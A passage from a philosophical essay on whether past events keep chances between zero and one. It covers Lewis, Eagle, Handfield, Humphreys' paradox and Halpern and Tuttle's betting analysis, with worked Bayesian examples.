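Time matters less to the link between chance and credence than one might expect, because past chances can also guide present credences. Meacham gives the example of a coin toss in 1900. You know that the chance of heads just before the toss was 1/2, and you have no inadmissible evidence, so your credence in heads should be 1/2. A principle that linked today's credences only to today's chances couldn't explain this, because all you know about today's chance is that it is zero or one. Saying that you should have formed the credence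 in 1900 and kept it wouldn't help, because you weren't yet born.

Meacham proves that, given Lewis's other assumptions, the Principal Principle works just as well if it doesn't specify the time of the chance. If all you know is that the chance of A is x at some time, your credence in A should be x. The link between chance and credence therefore gives no reason by itself to think a chance changes once the event is over. The zero-or-one rule comes from Lewis's decision to make chance depend on the whole of history so far, and that decision needs a separate defence.

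### The argument from resilience

Eagle tries to defend the rule by looking at how people use chances to make predictions. He begins with an observation by the philosopher James M. Joyce. Suppose someone knows that a polonium atom has a half-life of 138.876 days. Nothing she learns about the past should change her credence that the atom will decay this week, unless it first makes her doubt the half-life. Lewis called credences like hers "resilient".

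If chance were like an adviser who reasons well from clients' facts but has no facts of their own, we would have to collect every relevant fact about the past before relying on it. Nobody does this before using a half-life, so Joyce inferred that a chance already reflects the relevant information about the past, even if the person who knows the chance lacks that information.

In Eagle's example, two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, both have a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be sunny. Alice knows that the chance is 0.5. Bob knows only that the chance is somewhere between zero and one, and he has no reason to favour any part of that range. They then learn that the last ten days were all sunny. Alice's credence stays at 0.5, because the sunny spell, though unlikely, gives her no reason to change her mind about tomorrow. Bob takes it as evidence that the chance of sun is high, and his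 credence rises well above 0.5. Both respond reasonably, although Bob is unlucky and ends up further from the true chance.

If Bob thought that the days were independent and that each had the same unknown chance of sun, a standard calculation would take his credence to 11/12, or about 92%. But the chance of a sunny day depends on the weather before it, and Eagle's argument relies on this. Earlier tosses of a coin Alice knew to be fair wouldn't change her credence about the next toss, because they have no bearing on it. Earlier weather does affect tomorrow's, and Eagle's explanation for why her credence still doesn't change is that the chance of 0.5 already reflects the ten sunny days, even though she hadn't heard about them.

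He then generalises. The chance of an outcome at a time takes into account everything causally relevant to the outcome that has happened by then. Let Ch be the initial chance function supplied by the laws of nature. Let R_t be the information about what has happened up to t that is causally relevant to any of the outcomes Ch covers. Then

Ch_t(A) = Ch(A | R_t)

Let A be "the noon toss lands heads". At 11:59, R_t includes the coin's shape and how someone is about to toss it, but not the result, so the chance of A can be 1/2. By one o'clock the coin has landed, and the result can affect later events, such as who collects on a bet. If it landed heads, R_t now includes A, and the probability of A given information that includes A is one. Nothing later can remove A from R_t, so the chance stays at one. People can talk about this chance without knowing what is in R_t, just as they can say "now"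 without knowing the time.

Eagle also reaches the result by a slightly different argument. The chance at a time makes an outcome probabilistically independent of all relevant events that have already happened. An outcome is relevant to itself, so a past outcome must be independent of itself. If its chance is p, independence requires p = p × p, which is true only if p is zero or one. Since the outcome happened, its chance is one.

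One might object that chances depend on more than causes. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer, someone casts two independent spells. The first has a 0.5 chance of causing A and B together, and the second has a 0.5 chance of causing B and C together. A and B happen but C doesn't, so only the first spell worked. The second spell didn't cause B, but it still raised the chance of B from 0.5 to 0.75. Eagle accepts this and claims only that chances must take causes into account, not that causes alone fix their values.

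Past events that make no difference to anything later are more of a problem. Suppose an atom decayed long ago and left no trace. The decay belongs in R_t only if it counts as relevant to itself, and events don't ordinarily cause themselves. Eagle says R_t contains "most if not all" historical information, and such a decay may be an exception.

Hoefer could accept the whole Alice case, because it concerns a future outcome. The sunny spell bears on tomorrow's weather only through tomorrow's chance, so it is admissible by his standard as well as by Lewis's. He would object only when Eagle moves from tomorrow's weather to yesterday's. But the function that gives sun tomorrow a chance of 0.5 in the light of ten sunny days is conditional on those ten days, so it gives each of them a probability of one. Anyone who says that yesterday's sun still has a chance of 0.5 must therefore be using a different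 function for yesterday. Hoefer can do this because he doesn't assume that chances extend to most propositions, but someone who wants a single function to cover everything at a given time can't.

### The argument from "can"

Eagle's other argument, in *Deterministic Chance* (2011), starts from language. He points out that it sounds contradictory to say that a coin can land heads when tossed but has no chance of doing so, or that it can't land heads but has some chance. He proposes that something has some chance of happening if and only if it can happen, and a chance of one if and only if it must. He admits that this simple principle is not exactly right, partly because his examples concern what a coin can do whenever someone tosses it, rather than on one occasion.

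What can happen depends on which facts we hold fixed. Lewis's example was that he could speak Finnish, given the shape of his larynx, but couldn't, given that he had never learned it. Eagle argues that we normally hold the past fixed. If a coin landed tails yesterday, nobody says it can still land heads yesterday. "Can this coin land heads yesterday?" is barely grammatical, and asking it draws attention to how the coin landed. "Could this coin have landed heads yesterday?" is a sensible question, but it leads us to imagine a different past. If the coin can't now land heads yesterday, then heads has a chance of zero and tails has a chance of one.

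The facts we hold fixed can change during a conversation. We may say that a gravely ill rich man can improve his children's finances, then stop saying so when we learn that his will leaves everything to an animal shelter. Eagle's explanation is that we have started holding the will fixed, so "he can help his children" no longer makes the same claim. If "chance" is tied to "can", its meaning shifts in the same way. Eagle therefore concludes only that, in most conversations about actual chances, "chance" refers to a probability function that gives earlier events only zero or one.

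That is a claim about the word "can", and it may not tell us much about the world. The oddness of "this coin can land heads yesterday" is weak evidence that the sentence is false, because it is just as odd if the coin did land heads. In that case, heads has a chance of one by the zero-or-one rule, so the coin can land heads by Eagle's principle. The sentence may sound odd only because it combines a present-tense verb with "yesterday". "It can't have landed heads yesterday" is good English, but people usually say it to mean that they are sure it didn't, which is a statement about their evidence.

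Ordinary speech also provides evidence against the rule. In *Chance and Context*, Handfield and Wilson (2014) imagine someone who judges before a football match that St Kilda has a 1/2 chance of winning, and who hasn't heard the score now that the match is over. They think ordinary speech seems to allow chances between zero and one even for events that people know to be past. A defender of the rule can reply that someone who says "there's a fifty-fifty chance they won" is reporting a credence. That may be right, but we can't tell from the sentence alone.

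Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, describes a similar deadlock over the word "possible". Philosophers on both sides of the debate about chance and determinism agree that anything with some chance of happening is possible, but they mean different things by "possible", so their agreement doesn't resolve the debate. To avoid the word, Eagle suggests the principle that if it is already settled that something is false, it has no chance of being true. In the labyrinth, the walker's success becomes settled at 11:49, the moment its chance reaches one.

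This principle and the assumption that the past is settled together imply the zero-or-one rule. Rejecting the principle means saying that something can have a chance of happening even though it is already settled that it won't. That sounds wrong, which is some reason to accept the principle. But Hoefer already holds that the chance of heads on yesterday's toss is 1/2 even though the coin landed tails, so he would deny that the principle applies to past tosses.

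The way people use the word "chance" can show which quantity they usually mean by it. The value of that quantity for a particular toss then depends on the toss, not on how anyone talks. But usage can't show that only one objective probability is worth having. Lewis and Hoefer agree that the coin landed tails, that heads had a chance of 1/2 just before the toss, and that someone who hasn't heard the result should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. They disagree about which number to call the chance of heads today.

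### Chance as the best available advice

In a 2012 book, Toby Handfield proposed a definition of chance that could make the rule false. He defined the chance of an outcome at a time as the degree of belief recommended by the best advice we can identify, given the information available at that time. The definition needs the words "we can identify" because the best advice of all would be to believe every truth and no falsehoods, and nobody can identify that advice.

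On this account, a past event that we know about has a chance of one, but it is less clear what chance a past event has if nobody can find out about it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the dark and melts it down before anyone sees how it landed. One adviser might recommend a high credence in heads and another a low one, and no available evidence would favour either. Eagle argues that there may then be no best identifiable advice, which would leave the chance of heads undefined. Even if there is best advice, nothing guarantees that it recommends zero or one. Handfield counts information as available if we could get it by a suitable investigation, which solves the problem for a coin hidden under a hand but not for the melted one.

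Handfield and Wilson develop the account by letting the conversation determine which ways of finding out count. During a game of poker, the available evidence is whatever a player could know without breaking the rules. The order of the deck is settled once the dealer finishes shuffling, and in a simple game without betting or discarding, that order determines who will win. Yet television broadcasts show each player's chance of winning, calculated from the visible cards, and Handfield and Wilson regard these figures as genuine chances. One of their reasons is that poker would still be a game of chance if physics turned out to be deterministic, whereas on Lewis's account every chance would then be zero or one.

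Eagle's best-known objection to Handfield's account uses a crystal ball. Suppose the ball shows that a fair, untossed coin will land heads. Someone who sees this should be confident of heads, but she can still believe that the chance is 0.5. On Handfield's account, the chance must be high because the information is available. Eagle compares this to insisting that something is necessarily true as soon as we have information that it is true.

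Whether the objection works depends on how the crystal ball gets its information. Meacham argues that the chance can't stay at 0.5 if the ball is infallible. Its prediction is already part of history, and a history containing an infallible prediction of heads guarantees heads, so the chance of heads is already one. If the ball is fallible, someone who knows the whole history and the chance of 0.5 is unreasonable to trust it completely. Eagle can keep the chance at 0.5 and the ball trustworthy only by excluding its message from the facts that fix the chance. He could do so if the toss itself caused the message by backward causation.

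Hoefer argues that learning a result overrides the chance in the same way for future events as for past ones, so it gives us no reason to treat past chances as special. If a crystal ball shows that the next toss will land heads, our credence in tails should be close to zero, whatever the chance of tails is. Lewis's followers can answer him with Meacham's argument, since they hold that a report from the future would either change the chance or not deserve to be trusted.

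Eagle also uses the melted coin to make another objection. Suppose you know that the chance of heads is now either zero or one, and you think the two are equally likely. Your credence should be 0.5, and if this is the best advice available, Handfield's account makes the chance 0.5. But you arrived at 0.5 by averaging two hypotheses about the chance, and if the chance is 0.5, both hypotheses are false. Handfield could reply that nobody can know that a chance is either zero or one, but Eagle sees no independent reason to believe this.

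Eagle also doubts that the account gives the right result for poker. Looking through the deck is cheating, but it would still reveal the order of the cards. The rules of poker restrict how people may play, not what they could know. Once someone asks what could be known, it is hard to ignore the possibility of looking, and the chances then become zero or one.

Handfield and Wilson describe many chance functions, each based on a different body of evidence, and their poker chances are only one of these. They show that functions based on more detailed evidence override less detailed ones, so a player who learned the order of the deck should stop using the poker chances. Lewis's chances are based on the complete history up to the present, so they override all those based on only part of that history. One could argue from this that Lewis's chances are the real ones, and that the order of the deck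 therefore has a chance of zero or one.

If the real chances were the ones that nothing overrides, tomorrow's coin toss would also have a chance of zero or one. Handfield and Wilson describe a function based on the complete history of the world, including the future, which assigns one to every truth and zero to every falsehood. It overrides Lewis's chances just as his override the poker chances. A defender of the zero-or-one rule therefore needs a reason to include the whole past but not the future. Eagle's reason is that only what has already happened can cause what happens next, so the rule depends on the assumption that causes never come after their effects.

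## How to work out a credence about an event that has already happened

People who disagree about today's chance that yesterday's coin toss landed heads can still agree on what someone who missed the toss should believe. She should start from the chance the result had beforehand, then take account of any evidence about how the coin landed. Suppose the coin had a 0.3 chance of landing heads, and a witness tells her that it did. He reports results correctly 90% of the time, whichever way the coin lands. She can work out her credence in four steps.

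1. Find the chance of each result just before the toss: 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails.
2. Take these chances as starting credences.
3. Work out how probable the evidence was given each result. The witness had a 0.9 chance of saying "heads" if the coin landed heads, and a 0.1 chance if it landed tails.
4. Multiply each starting credence by the matching number from step 3, then divide the figure for heads by the total.

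Step 4 gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for heads and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for tails. Her credence in heads should be 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, even though the chance of heads is either one or zero under the zero-or-one rule.

In 1,000 such tosses, about 300 land heads and 700 land tails. The witness correctly says "heads" after about 270 of the 300, and mistakenly says it after about 70 of the 700. So about 270 of his 340 reports of heads are correct, which is 79%.

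If the coin had only a 0.01 chance of heads and the witness is right 90% of the time, his report of heads should leave her with a credence of about 0.08 that it landed heads, because most of his reports of heads would be mistakes. For a fair coin, her credence should be 0.9, because the two starting credences are equal and cancel out.

She can update on further evidence in the same way. If a second witness is equally reliable, makes his mistakes independently of the first and also says "heads", the figures become 0.243 and 0.007, and her credence rises to about 0.97. If he says "tails", the two reports cancel and her credence returns to 0.3. If he is only repeating what the first witness told him, his report adds no new evidence.

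Suppose the coin in fact landed tails. The first report then moved her credence from 0.3 to 0.79, further from both the truth and the present chance of heads, which is zero. She still responded reasonably to what she heard.

### Which chance to start from

Sometimes a person knows the chance an event had at several earlier times. In Lewis's labyrinth, the walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon was 42% at 11:00 and 26% at 11:30. Someone who learns both figures the next day, and nothing else, should start from 26%. Lewis points out that the 11:30 figure is inadmissible at 11:00, because it reveals the walker's bad luck in the first half hour. The 26% figure already reflects that bad luck, so if that person also hears about the wrong turns, they shouldn't count them again in step 3.

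Some evidence makes the starting chance irrelevant. Lewis mentions a witness who reports only that the coin landed heads in nine of a group of ten tosses that included the noon toss. Suppose the listener is sure that this is true, and that the tosses were independent and all had the same chance of heads. Her credence that the noon toss landed heads should then be 9/10, even if the chance of heads was 0.3. The single tail could have come on any of the ten tosses, and these ten possible sequences were equally probable whatever the coin's bias. The noon toss is heads in nine of them.

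If she doesn't know what the chance was, she has to average. In another of Lewis's examples, a person has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be

(27% × 50%) + (22% × 35%) + (51% × 80%) = 62%

If the toss is already over and she has heard nothing about the result, 62% is the starting credence for step 2.

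### The expected-chance rule

Lewis's calculation is an instance of the expected-chance rule: credence in an outcome equals the average of its possible chances, weighted by credence in each. In symbols, for an outcome A with finitely many possible chances,

C(A) = the sum, over each possible value x, of x × C(the chance of A is x)

We can check the rule on the first witness's report. The listener has a credence of 0.79 that the chance of heads is now one, and 0.21 that it is now zero. The weighted average is 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.79, which is her credence in heads.

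She couldn't have found the 0.79 this way. Under the zero-or-one rule, the chance of heads is now one if the coin landed heads and zero if it didn't, so she needs her credence in heads before she can fill in the weights. The 0.79 came from the earlier chance and the reliability of the witness. This method is more useful when the outcome is still to come, as in Lewis's example, because a person can then have opinions about the coin's bias before she has any about the toss.

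Her credence is 0.79 even though she is certain that the present chance is not 0.79. This is consistent because her credence is an average of the chances she considers possible rather than a guess at the actual one, and an average needn't be one of the numbers averaged. For example, the mean score on a fair die is 3.5, which is not a possible score on a single roll. Similarly, Lewis's 62% isn't one of the three chances the person considers possible.

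If the listener instead adopted the likelier of the two chances as her credence, she would be certain that the coin landed heads, and therefore that the chance of heads is now one. That would conflict with her credence of 0.21 that the chance is now zero. To be consistent without changing her opinion about the chance, she must have a credence of 0.79 in heads.

To apply the rule, the listener also has to choose a time by which all of her evidence has become part of history. The present qualifies unless she has information from the future. The time just before the toss does not qualify, because the witness's report is inadmissible relative to that time. She is sure that the chance of heads was 0.3 then, so the average of the chances she considers possible for that time is 0.3, but her credence, given the report, is 0.79.

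The difference is easy to miss when the earlier chance is unknown. If the same witness tells the person with three hypotheses about the coin that it landed heads, her credence in heads rises from 62% to 0.558/0.596, or about 94%. The report is also some evidence about the bias, so her credence that the chance had been 80% rises from 51% to about 63%. If she averaged the possible earlier chances again with her new weights, she would get only 67%, which is a sensible credence for the next toss of the same coin but far too low for the toss the witness saw.

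### Deriving the rule from Haddawy's constraint

The logic described earlier has an operator for chance but none for credence. Haddawy, in *Believing Change and Changing Belief*, adds one, along with a constraint that connects the two. G(t, w) is again the group of histories that share the past of history w up to t. Let C(t; A) be a person's credence in A at t. The constraint is

C(t; A | G(t, w)) = the chance of A at t in w

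Credence at a time, given the complete history up to that time, equals the chance at that time. This closely resembles Lewis's second version of the Principal Principle, which also conditions on a theory of how chance depends on history. Haddawy doesn't need to mention the theory because his trees already assign a chance distribution to each group.

The expected-chance rule follows in three lines.

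1. At any time, the groups do not overlap and between them contain every history. So C(t; A) is the sum, over the groups, of C(t; group) × C(t; A | group). This is the ordinary law of total probability.
2. By the constraint, C(t; A | group) is the chance of A at t in that group.
3. So C(t; A) is the sum, over the groups, of C(t; group) × the chance of A in that group.

Haddawy replaces the sum with an integral to allow for infinitely many groups, but the reasoning is the same.

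With the first witness, the possible histories so far fall into four groups, according to how the coin landed and what he said. The listener heard him say "heads", so she gives no credence to the two groups in which he said "tails". She divides her credence between the other two in the ratio 27 to 7, with the larger share going to the group in which the coin landed heads. The chance of heads is one in that group and zero in the other, so her credence in heads is (27/34 × 1) + (7/34 × 0) = 27/34.

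Now keep only the groups in which the chance of A has some particular value x. Within each of them, credence in A is x, and any average of equal numbers is that same number. So credence in A, given that its chance is x, is x:

C(t; A | the chance of A at t is x) = x

Haddawy follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in calling this Miller's principle, after David Miller, and proves that it holds for later chances. If all someone knows about next week's draw is that the chance of a certain result will be 0.6 tomorrow, her credence in that result should be 0.6 today. The theorem cannot extend to earlier chances. In the witness example, the listener is certain that yesterday's chance of heads was 0.3, but her credence in heads is 0.79.

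The proof depends on the constraint, which is itself a principle about how chance should guide credence. Haddawy adopts it because it is reasonable to expect a rational person's beliefs about chance to obey it, and he cites Skyrms's argument that Miller's principle is a plausible way of taking in information about chance. Someone who doubted that chance should guide credence at all would reject the constraint for the same reason. The derivation shows that a rule about complete histories, which nobody ever knows, determines what to believe on partial evidence.

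Van Fraassen had proved a more general result for his own trees. According to Haddawy, it can be written

C(t; A | Y) = the expected chance of A at t, given Y

where the truth of Y depends only on history up to t. If Y is "the witness said heads", this gives the listener's 0.79. If Y is "the chance of A is x", it gives Miller's principle. Adding further facts about history to Y gives the Principal Principle for historical evidence.

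Skyrms starts from credence and defines an objective chance, or propensity, as a highly resilient subjective probability, one that other information hardly changes. He separately requires it to obey Miller's principle, and shows that subjective probabilities are then averages of the objective ones. He also noticed that two events can be independent under every chance distribution a person considers possible and still be dependent in her credences. For example, how the coin landed and what the witness said are both settled now, so each has a chance of one or zero, and an event with such a chance is independent of every other event. The two are still strongly correlated in the listener's credences, which is why the report is worth hearing.

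### What has happened and what a person has learned

Standard probability theory can express both chance and credence with a single starting function P. The chance of A at a time is P(A | H), where H is everything that has happened up to then. A person's credence in A is P(A | E), where E is the part of H that she has learned. The table lists the four groups from the witness case, with the probability each had before the toss.

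| What has happened | Probability before the toss | Chance of heads now | Listener's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the witness says "heads" | 0.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Heads, and the witness says "tails" | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tails, and the witness says "heads" | 0.07 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Tails, and the witness says "tails" | 0.63 | 0 | 0.05 |

The chance depends on how the coin landed, but the listener's credence depends only on what the witness said, because his words are her only evidence. Each credence is the average of the chances in the rows she can't tell apart, weighted by the rows' probabilities. For the rows in which he said "heads", that is (0.27 × 1 + 0.07 × 0)/0.34, or about 0.79.

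Probabilists call the general fact behind this the tower property. If F is the collection of all questions that history up to now has answered, and G is the smaller collection of those whose answers the person knows, then

P(A | G) = the expected value of P(A | F), given G

If A is about the past, F already includes whether A happened, so P(A | F) is zero or one (the zero-or-one rule). P(A | G) can still be anything from zero to one.

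The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the person's starting credences agree with P, which means that she knows how the chances work, including the coin's bias and the witness's reliability. The second is that G is part of F, so she can't know anything about the future that the past doesn't settle. If she had a reliable crystal ball, her credence might differ from the average of the present chances.

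Lewis noticed that credence changes over time as chance does, except that we condition on what the person has learned in the meantime, not on everything that has happened. At the toss, the chance of heads goes from 0.3 to one with probability 0.3, or to zero with probability 0.7. When the witness speaks, the listener's credence goes from 0.3 to 0.79 with probability 0.34, or to about 0.045 with probability 0.66. In both cases, the average of the possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3.

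Lewis also pictures all possible worlds spread out on a surface and divided into tiny squares, so that worlds in the same square share the same history up to now and the same laws of chance. The worlds where A is true are black and the rest are white. When the picture is blurred until nothing smaller than a square is visible, each square becomes a shade of grey, and the darker it is, the higher the chance of A. If A is about the past, it is either true in every world in a square or false in every one, so each square stays pure black or white. A person who doesn't know which square she is in has to blur several squares together, which makes them grey again.

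### Humphreys' paradox

The listener's 0.79 is a credence about an earlier event, the toss, given a later one, the report. Such credences are ordinary, and doctors form them when they reason from a symptom to its cause. It is harder to say whether an earlier event also has an objective chance given a later one.

The question matters most to people who think of chances as propensities, meaning tendencies of a physical set-up to produce particular outcomes. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, gives the example of catching influenza. A person who meets a carrier has some propensity to fall ill later. The usual rules of probability also let us calculate the reverse, the probability that he met a carrier given that he later falls ill. But falling ill on Friday has no tendency to produce a meeting the previous Monday, so it is unclear what this second probability could measure.

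Humphreys had turned this worry into a formal contradiction in 1985. A source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Take a time before the photon could reach the mirror, and consider its propensities at that time. He makes four assumptions:

- If the photon hits the mirror, it has some propensity to pass through.
- Its propensity to hit the mirror is more than zero and less than one.
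- If it misses the mirror, it has no propensity to pass through.
- The propensity to hit the mirror is the same given that the photon later passes through, given that it doesn't, and given neither. Humphreys calls this conditional independence.

Suppose a photon has a 0.5 propensity to hit the mirror and, if it hits, a 0.5 propensity to pass through. Its propensity to hit and pass through is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its propensity to pass through without hitting is zero. By Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the four-step calculation, the propensity to hit given that the photon passes through is 0.25/(0.25 + 0) = 1. But by conditional independence it is 0.5, which contradicts the first result.

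We can reach a contradiction without Bayes' theorem. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If we start with hitting, the propensity to hit and pass through is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we start with passing through and use conditional independence, the same propensity is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The fourth assumption is the one most people would question, but there is some reason to accept it. If we replaced the mirror with an opaque one, no photons would pass through, but they would hit it as often as before, so what happens at the mirror doesn't affect how many photons reach it.

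Much depends on what "given" means. Humphreys describes four ways of understanding a conditional propensity, which would give different answers for the photon.

| What the conditional propensity measures | Hitting, given passing through | Hitting, given not passing through |
|---|---|---|
| The set-up's tendency to produce both events, divided by its tendency to produce the later one | 1 | 1/3 |
| The tendency to hit as it develops through time, which later events can't affect | 1/2 | 1/2 |
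| The tendency once the later event has occurred, when the earlier one is already fixed | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| How strongly the later event causes the earlier one | 0 | 0 |

Only the numbers in the top row satisfy the usual rules of probability. Humphreys concludes that propensities are not probabilities in the standard sense, and that no interpretation avoids the problem. He thinks conditional independence holds even on the top row's interpretation, so he would not accept the numbers there. Those who have replied to him disagree about whether those numbers are real chances.

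### Dating the chance

David Miller replies that we should pay attention to the time at which a conditional chance holds. On his account, the chance at t of A given C is the propensity of the world at t to develop into one where A happens, given that it develops into one where C happens. If both events are still to come at t, it doesn't matter which comes first. Supposing at t that C will happen is different from supposing that C has already happened, so the first supposition needn't settle whether A happens.

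Suppose a fair coin is tossed three times. Before the first toss, each of the eight possible sequences has a chance of 1/8. Three of them contain two heads and one tail (HHT, HTH and THH), and two of those three begin with heads. So, before any toss, the chance that the first lands heads given two heads and one tail in all is (2/8)/(3/8) = 2/3. Eagle uses the same example, but a 2012 draft of his paper mistakenly reverses the two events. The chance of two heads and one tail, given that the first toss lands heads, is 1/2.

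The 2/3 no longer holds after the first toss. If the coin landed heads, the chance that the first toss was heads is one, and it remains one given that the sequence will contain two heads and one tail. If the coin landed tails, both chances are zero. The 2/3 is therefore the chance of an earlier event given a later one, but it holds only while the earlier event is still in the future. Lewis defines conditional chance as a ratio of two chances at the same time, so he can accept the 2/3 without giving up the zero-or-one rule.

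On this account, conditional independence is false of the photon. In every history where the photon passes through, it first hits the mirror, so the chance of hitting given passing through is one. McCurdy (1996), in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities*, defends the same answer without Bayes' theorem. As Humphreys quotes him, McCurdy argues that the apparatus can't produce a photon that passes through unless it also produces one that hits the mirror. He adds that the two events share causes in the initial arrangement.

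Humphreys answers with the example of a radioactive source completely surrounded by an imperfect detector. Whether the source emits an alpha particle in a given short period is purely a matter of chance, so nothing in the initial arrangement causes both the emission and the detection in the way McCurdy describes. Humphreys concludes that the propensity for emission is the same whether or not the detector later registers the particle. This is a good objection to McCurdy's remark about shared causes, but the ratio doesn't depend on that remark. The detector can't register the particle unless the source emits it, so the chance of both emission and detection equals the chance of detection, and their ratio is one.

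Humphreys's other objection is more fundamental. If a conditional propensity is only a ratio of two ordinary propensities, then no propensity connects the later event with the earlier one. The set-up has tendencies to produce various combinations of events, and the conditional propensity is just calculated from those. Humphreys thinks this saves the probability calculus by removing what made conditional propensities interesting, which is that a condition can physically affect a disposition.

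*Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, a 2011 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, suggests that we can keep both notions of conditional chance if we write them differently. In one, the condition describes the set-up that produces the outcome, as when we ask for the chance of heads "given" a toss. In the other, the set-up stays the same and we compare the chances of its possible outcomes. Replacing the mirror changes the set-up and leaves the chance of hitting it at 0.5. Within the original set-up, the chance of hitting the mirror given passing through it is one. On Schwarz's reading, there is no paradox because these two statements don't conflict.

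Donald Gillies keeps the ratio in another way, by treating propensities as being about long runs. Humphreys discusses how Gillies applies this to an example from the philosophers John Earman and Wesley Salmon, in which a factory has two machines. One makes 800 frisbees a day, of which 1% are defective, and the other makes 200, of which 2% are defective. On an average day the first machine makes 8 defective frisbees and the second makes 4, so the probability that a defective one came from the first is 8/12, or 2/3. For Gillies, this means that if we picked a frisbee every day and counted only the days when it was defective, about two thirds of those frisbees would have come from the first machine. This explains the 2/3 as a propensity to produce a frequency, but it gives no chance for a particular frisbee, and the zero-or-one rule is about single events.

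### Treating the backward number as a credence

Someone could instead say that the numbers are credences, and deny that there are any chances of earlier events given later ones. A physicist who learns that the photon passed through should be certain that it hit the mirror. If she learns only that it didn't pass through, her credence that it hit should be 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. To get these numbers, she needs only the chance of hitting and the chance of passing through after a hit. Both are forward chances, meaning chances of later events given earlier ones. The witness calculation also used only forward chances, namely the coin's 0.3 chance of heads and the witness's chance of saying "heads" after each result.

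Treating the number as a credence also helps with Peter Milne's version of the paradox. He argued that by the time the later event has occurred, the earlier one has either happened or not, so its propensity given the later event must be zero or one. This is close to the zero-or-one rule, and it would conflict with the 1/3 for a photon that doesn't pass through if that number were a propensity, but it is the physicist's credence. Once the photon has failed to pass through, the chance of a hit is zero or one. She doesn't know which, so she averages the two possibilities, weighted by her credence in each: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3.

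In the example of the three tosses, 2/3 can be both a conditional chance before the tosses and a credence after them. Before the tosses, each of the eight possible sequences has a chance of 1/8. The conditional chance that the first toss lands heads, given two heads and one tail, is a ratio of two sums of those chances, so it is objective if those chances are objective. Someone who learns afterwards only that there were two heads and one tail should also have a credence of 2/3 that the first toss landed heads.

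*On background* goes further and makes every objective probability relative to a second proposition, which may describe only part of the world's history. A past event can then have an objective probability between zero and one, because the description may leave out the result. For example, 0.79 could be the objective probability of heads relative to the coin's bias and the witness's report. This doesn't contradict Lewis's zero-or-one rule, because his chances are relative to the complete history.

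### Giving up the probability calculus

Humphreys himself retains the concept of propensity but denies that propensities obey the standard rules of probability. In 1985 he suggested that probability theory might be a contingent theory, true of some things and false of others. Miller agrees at least that whether propensities obey it is a factual question.

A milder response is to change the probability axioms rather than abandon them. In *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, Lyon argues that Humphreys' original paradox disappears if propensity theorists adopt the axioms Alfréd Rényi published in 1955 and deny that there are any backward propensities. Rényi took conditional probability as basic and allowed it to exist for some conditions and not for others. A photon can then have a propensity to pass through a mirror given that it hits the mirror, without having a propensity to hit the mirror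 given that it passes through. Without that backward propensity, conditional independence no longer leads to a contradiction. Lyon thinks this is only a partial success, because the paradox is a special case of a more general problem that the new axioms don't solve.

*Propensities and pragmatism* rejects what it calls the identity thesis, the claim that propensities are probabilities. It recommends returning to Charles Peirce, the American pragmatist, who wrote about probabilistic dispositions. If a propensity is a disposition and not a probability, we have no reason to expect a backward propensity for every backward probability.

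Anyone who denies that chances obey the probability calculus must also give up part of the Principal Principle, because Lewis derived the laws of probability for chance from that principle. Reasonable initial credences obey those laws, and conditioning on a proposition preserves them. Chance is what results from conditioning reasonable initial credences on history and the theory of chance, so it obeys the laws too. Humphreys is willing to give up that part of the principle. He finds it unattractive to let subjective probabilities constrain propensities, which are features of the world, though he admits that a gambler who ignores the way the world is may be ruined.

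The listener can use the four steps whichever view is right. She needs a starting credence of 0.3, a credence of 0.9 that the witness would say "heads" after heads, and a credence of 0.1 that he would say it after tails. Forward propensities can supply all three. The rest of the calculation uses only her credences, which should obey the laws of probability even if propensities don't.

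## Betting on and reporting events that are settled but unknown

A person who is 50% confident that a coin landed heads can safely bet at even odds with some people but not with others. Halpern and Tuttle (1993) explained the difference with a betting game in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*. The two computer scientists studied distributed systems, in which many processors exchange messages and none has all the information. They wanted to know what it means for a processor to believe something with probability 0.99, because earlier papers had given conflicting answers.

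### Betting against someone who saw the coin

In one example, an agent tosses a fair coin and looks at it. Two other agents know that the coin is fair but never learn how it lands. An opponent names a payoff, and an uninformed agent can refuse or pay $1 for a bet that returns the payoff if the coin landed heads. If the agent assigns heads a probability of 1/2, it breaks even on average at a payoff of $2. More generally, an agent that assigns an outcome a probability of at least α should accept a $1 bet on it at any payoff of 1/α dollars or more.

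Before the toss, an uninformed agent can accept a bet from anyone that pays $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. After the toss, it can still accept the bet from another uninformed agent, whose offers can't depend on the result. But an agent who saw the coin can offer the bet only after tails. Over 1,000 tosses, anyone who accepts those offers will lose about $500 and win nothing. Raising the payoff to $1,000 wouldn't help, because the offer would still come only after tails.

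An agent betting on a coin that has already landed should use a probability of one half if the opponent knows no more than the agent does. If the opponent has seen the coin, the agent should treat the probability as "zero or one, I don't know which" and refuse the bet.

Halpern and Tuttle generalise this to opponents with any amount of knowledge. They calculate the probability of the outcome within the set of situations compatible with what the agent and the opponent know between them. The agent often can't tell which set this is, because it doesn't know what the opponent knows, so it should rely on the lowest probability it can't rule out. It will then at least break even on average, however the opponent decides which offers to make.

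Suppose, for example, that someone has rolled a fair die and the agent may bet that the number isn't a one.

| What the opponent knows | Probability that it isn't a one | Smallest safe payoff for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the roll | 5/6 | $1.20 |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 if even, 2/3 if odd | $1.50 |
| The number | 1 or 0 | None |

An opponent who knows only whether the number is odd or even could offer $1.20 only when it is odd. The agent would then win two bets in three but lose an average of 20 cents per bet.

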